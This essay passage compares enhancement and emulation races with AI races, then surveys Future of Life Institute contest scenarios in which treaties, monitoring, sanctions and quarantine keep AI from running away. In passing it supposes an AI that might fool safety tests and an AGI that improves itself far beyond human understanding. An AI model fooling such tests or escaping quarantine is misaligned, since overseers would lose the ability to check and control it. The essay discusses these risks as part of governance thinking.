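An agreement is easier to keep when cheating brings gains slowly. A state that secretly began genetic enhancement would wait 25 years for its first researchers, by which time the leaders who gave the order would probably have left office. A rival that started three years later would be only three years behind in a change that takes 65 years. But in the faster of the two emulation cases above, a state with a three-year lead would have completed four doublings and could run 16 times as many researchers on the same chips, so each side would have a strong reason to start first.

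Inspectors could detect emulation more easily than genetic enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that inspectors can detect a large data centre by its energy use, heat and chips, and emulated people would need data centres too. An embryo laboratory could fit in an ordinary clinic. A single permissive country could also offer genetic enhancement to parents from everywhere else, and a commenter on the same post suggested Singapore or Costa Rica as a place to develop it. A ban might therefore keep genetic enhancement rare for decades but never stop it completely.

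Benson-Tilsen warns that a government might pursue AGI more urgently to avoid falling behind if its rivals were enhancing their people and not sharing the method. A treaty that covered only human enhancement could have a similar effect by pushing the competition into AI, where each round of improvement is much shorter. To prevent a takeoff, states would have to limit their use of the fastest route available, which is also the one they would be most reluctant to give up.

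### How imagined worlds avoid a runaway

Under the rules of the Future of Life Institute's contest, entrants couldn't simply suppose that powerful AI was impossible, so they had to explain why it had done no great harm. The winners mostly chose restraint as their explanation.

In several entries, people agree to go slowly only after a scare. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley and Diana Gurvich, American and Chinese military AI systems misread each other's movements and almost start a war. Wagner said on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* podcast that countries respond with a treaty that concentrates dangerous AI research in one place and suppresses it elsewhere, much as they have tried to control uranium.

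Mako Yass's *To Light* replaces the near-war with a test result. As the Future of Life Institute podcast describes it, researchers might find that a new AI expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release, and the news could frighten governments into a global alliance. The plan depends on tests that an AI can't fool. In *Core Central*, by seven academics with links to Cambridge, one central AGI system eventually takes the world beyond nation states, according to the Future of Life Institute. According to notes by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, this comes about after a few scares about runaway AI, when countries require AI systems to be aligned and explainable and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

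In David Wood's scenario on dw2, leaders accept worldwide monitoring by narrow AI systems after several small conflicts. Any group that tries to get around the safety rules faces strict economic sanctions, but the rules don't prevent an intelligence explosion. In 2038 the AGI improves itself until its IQ is in effect 100 times as high, far beyond human understanding. Life stays recognisable because the AGI remains friendly and teaches people what it has learned. Mind phones become widespread two years later, so linked brains play no part in the explosion.

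*Hall of Mirrors*, by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, is the only one of the five that relies partly on a natural obstacle. High computing costs slow AI development, and political disputes keep funding low. The scenario's only AGI is kept in strict quarantine, and even people who hear the music it composes must be screened. Narrower AI systems do so much that most people neither know nor care how an AGI would differ, according to the entry's summary in Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

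| Scenario | What keeps powerful minds in check | Obstacle or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | A treaty to centralise dangerous AI | Choice |
| *To Light* | Tests of an AI's expectations, then a global alliance | Choice |
| *Core Central* | Safety rules, sanctions and one central system | Choice |
| David Wood's timeline | Monitoring and sanctions, then a friendly AGI | Choice |
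| *Hall of Mirrors* | Quarantine, high costs and low funding | Both |

These stories are evidence only of what thoughtful people find believable, and they had to end hopefully. None of the five worlds depends on a limit to human enhancement, and in *To Light* and Wood's timeline the strongest enhancements arrive only after AGI.

Vassar doubts that even his slower world is realistic. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he expects AGI to take longer than it does in the story, which is the main reason he thinks people will survive. He considers the world of *Hall of Mirrors* very unstable because it contains even one AGI, and says people there will sooner or later need a more permanent solution than keeping the AGI's interests narrow and hoping few people notice it.
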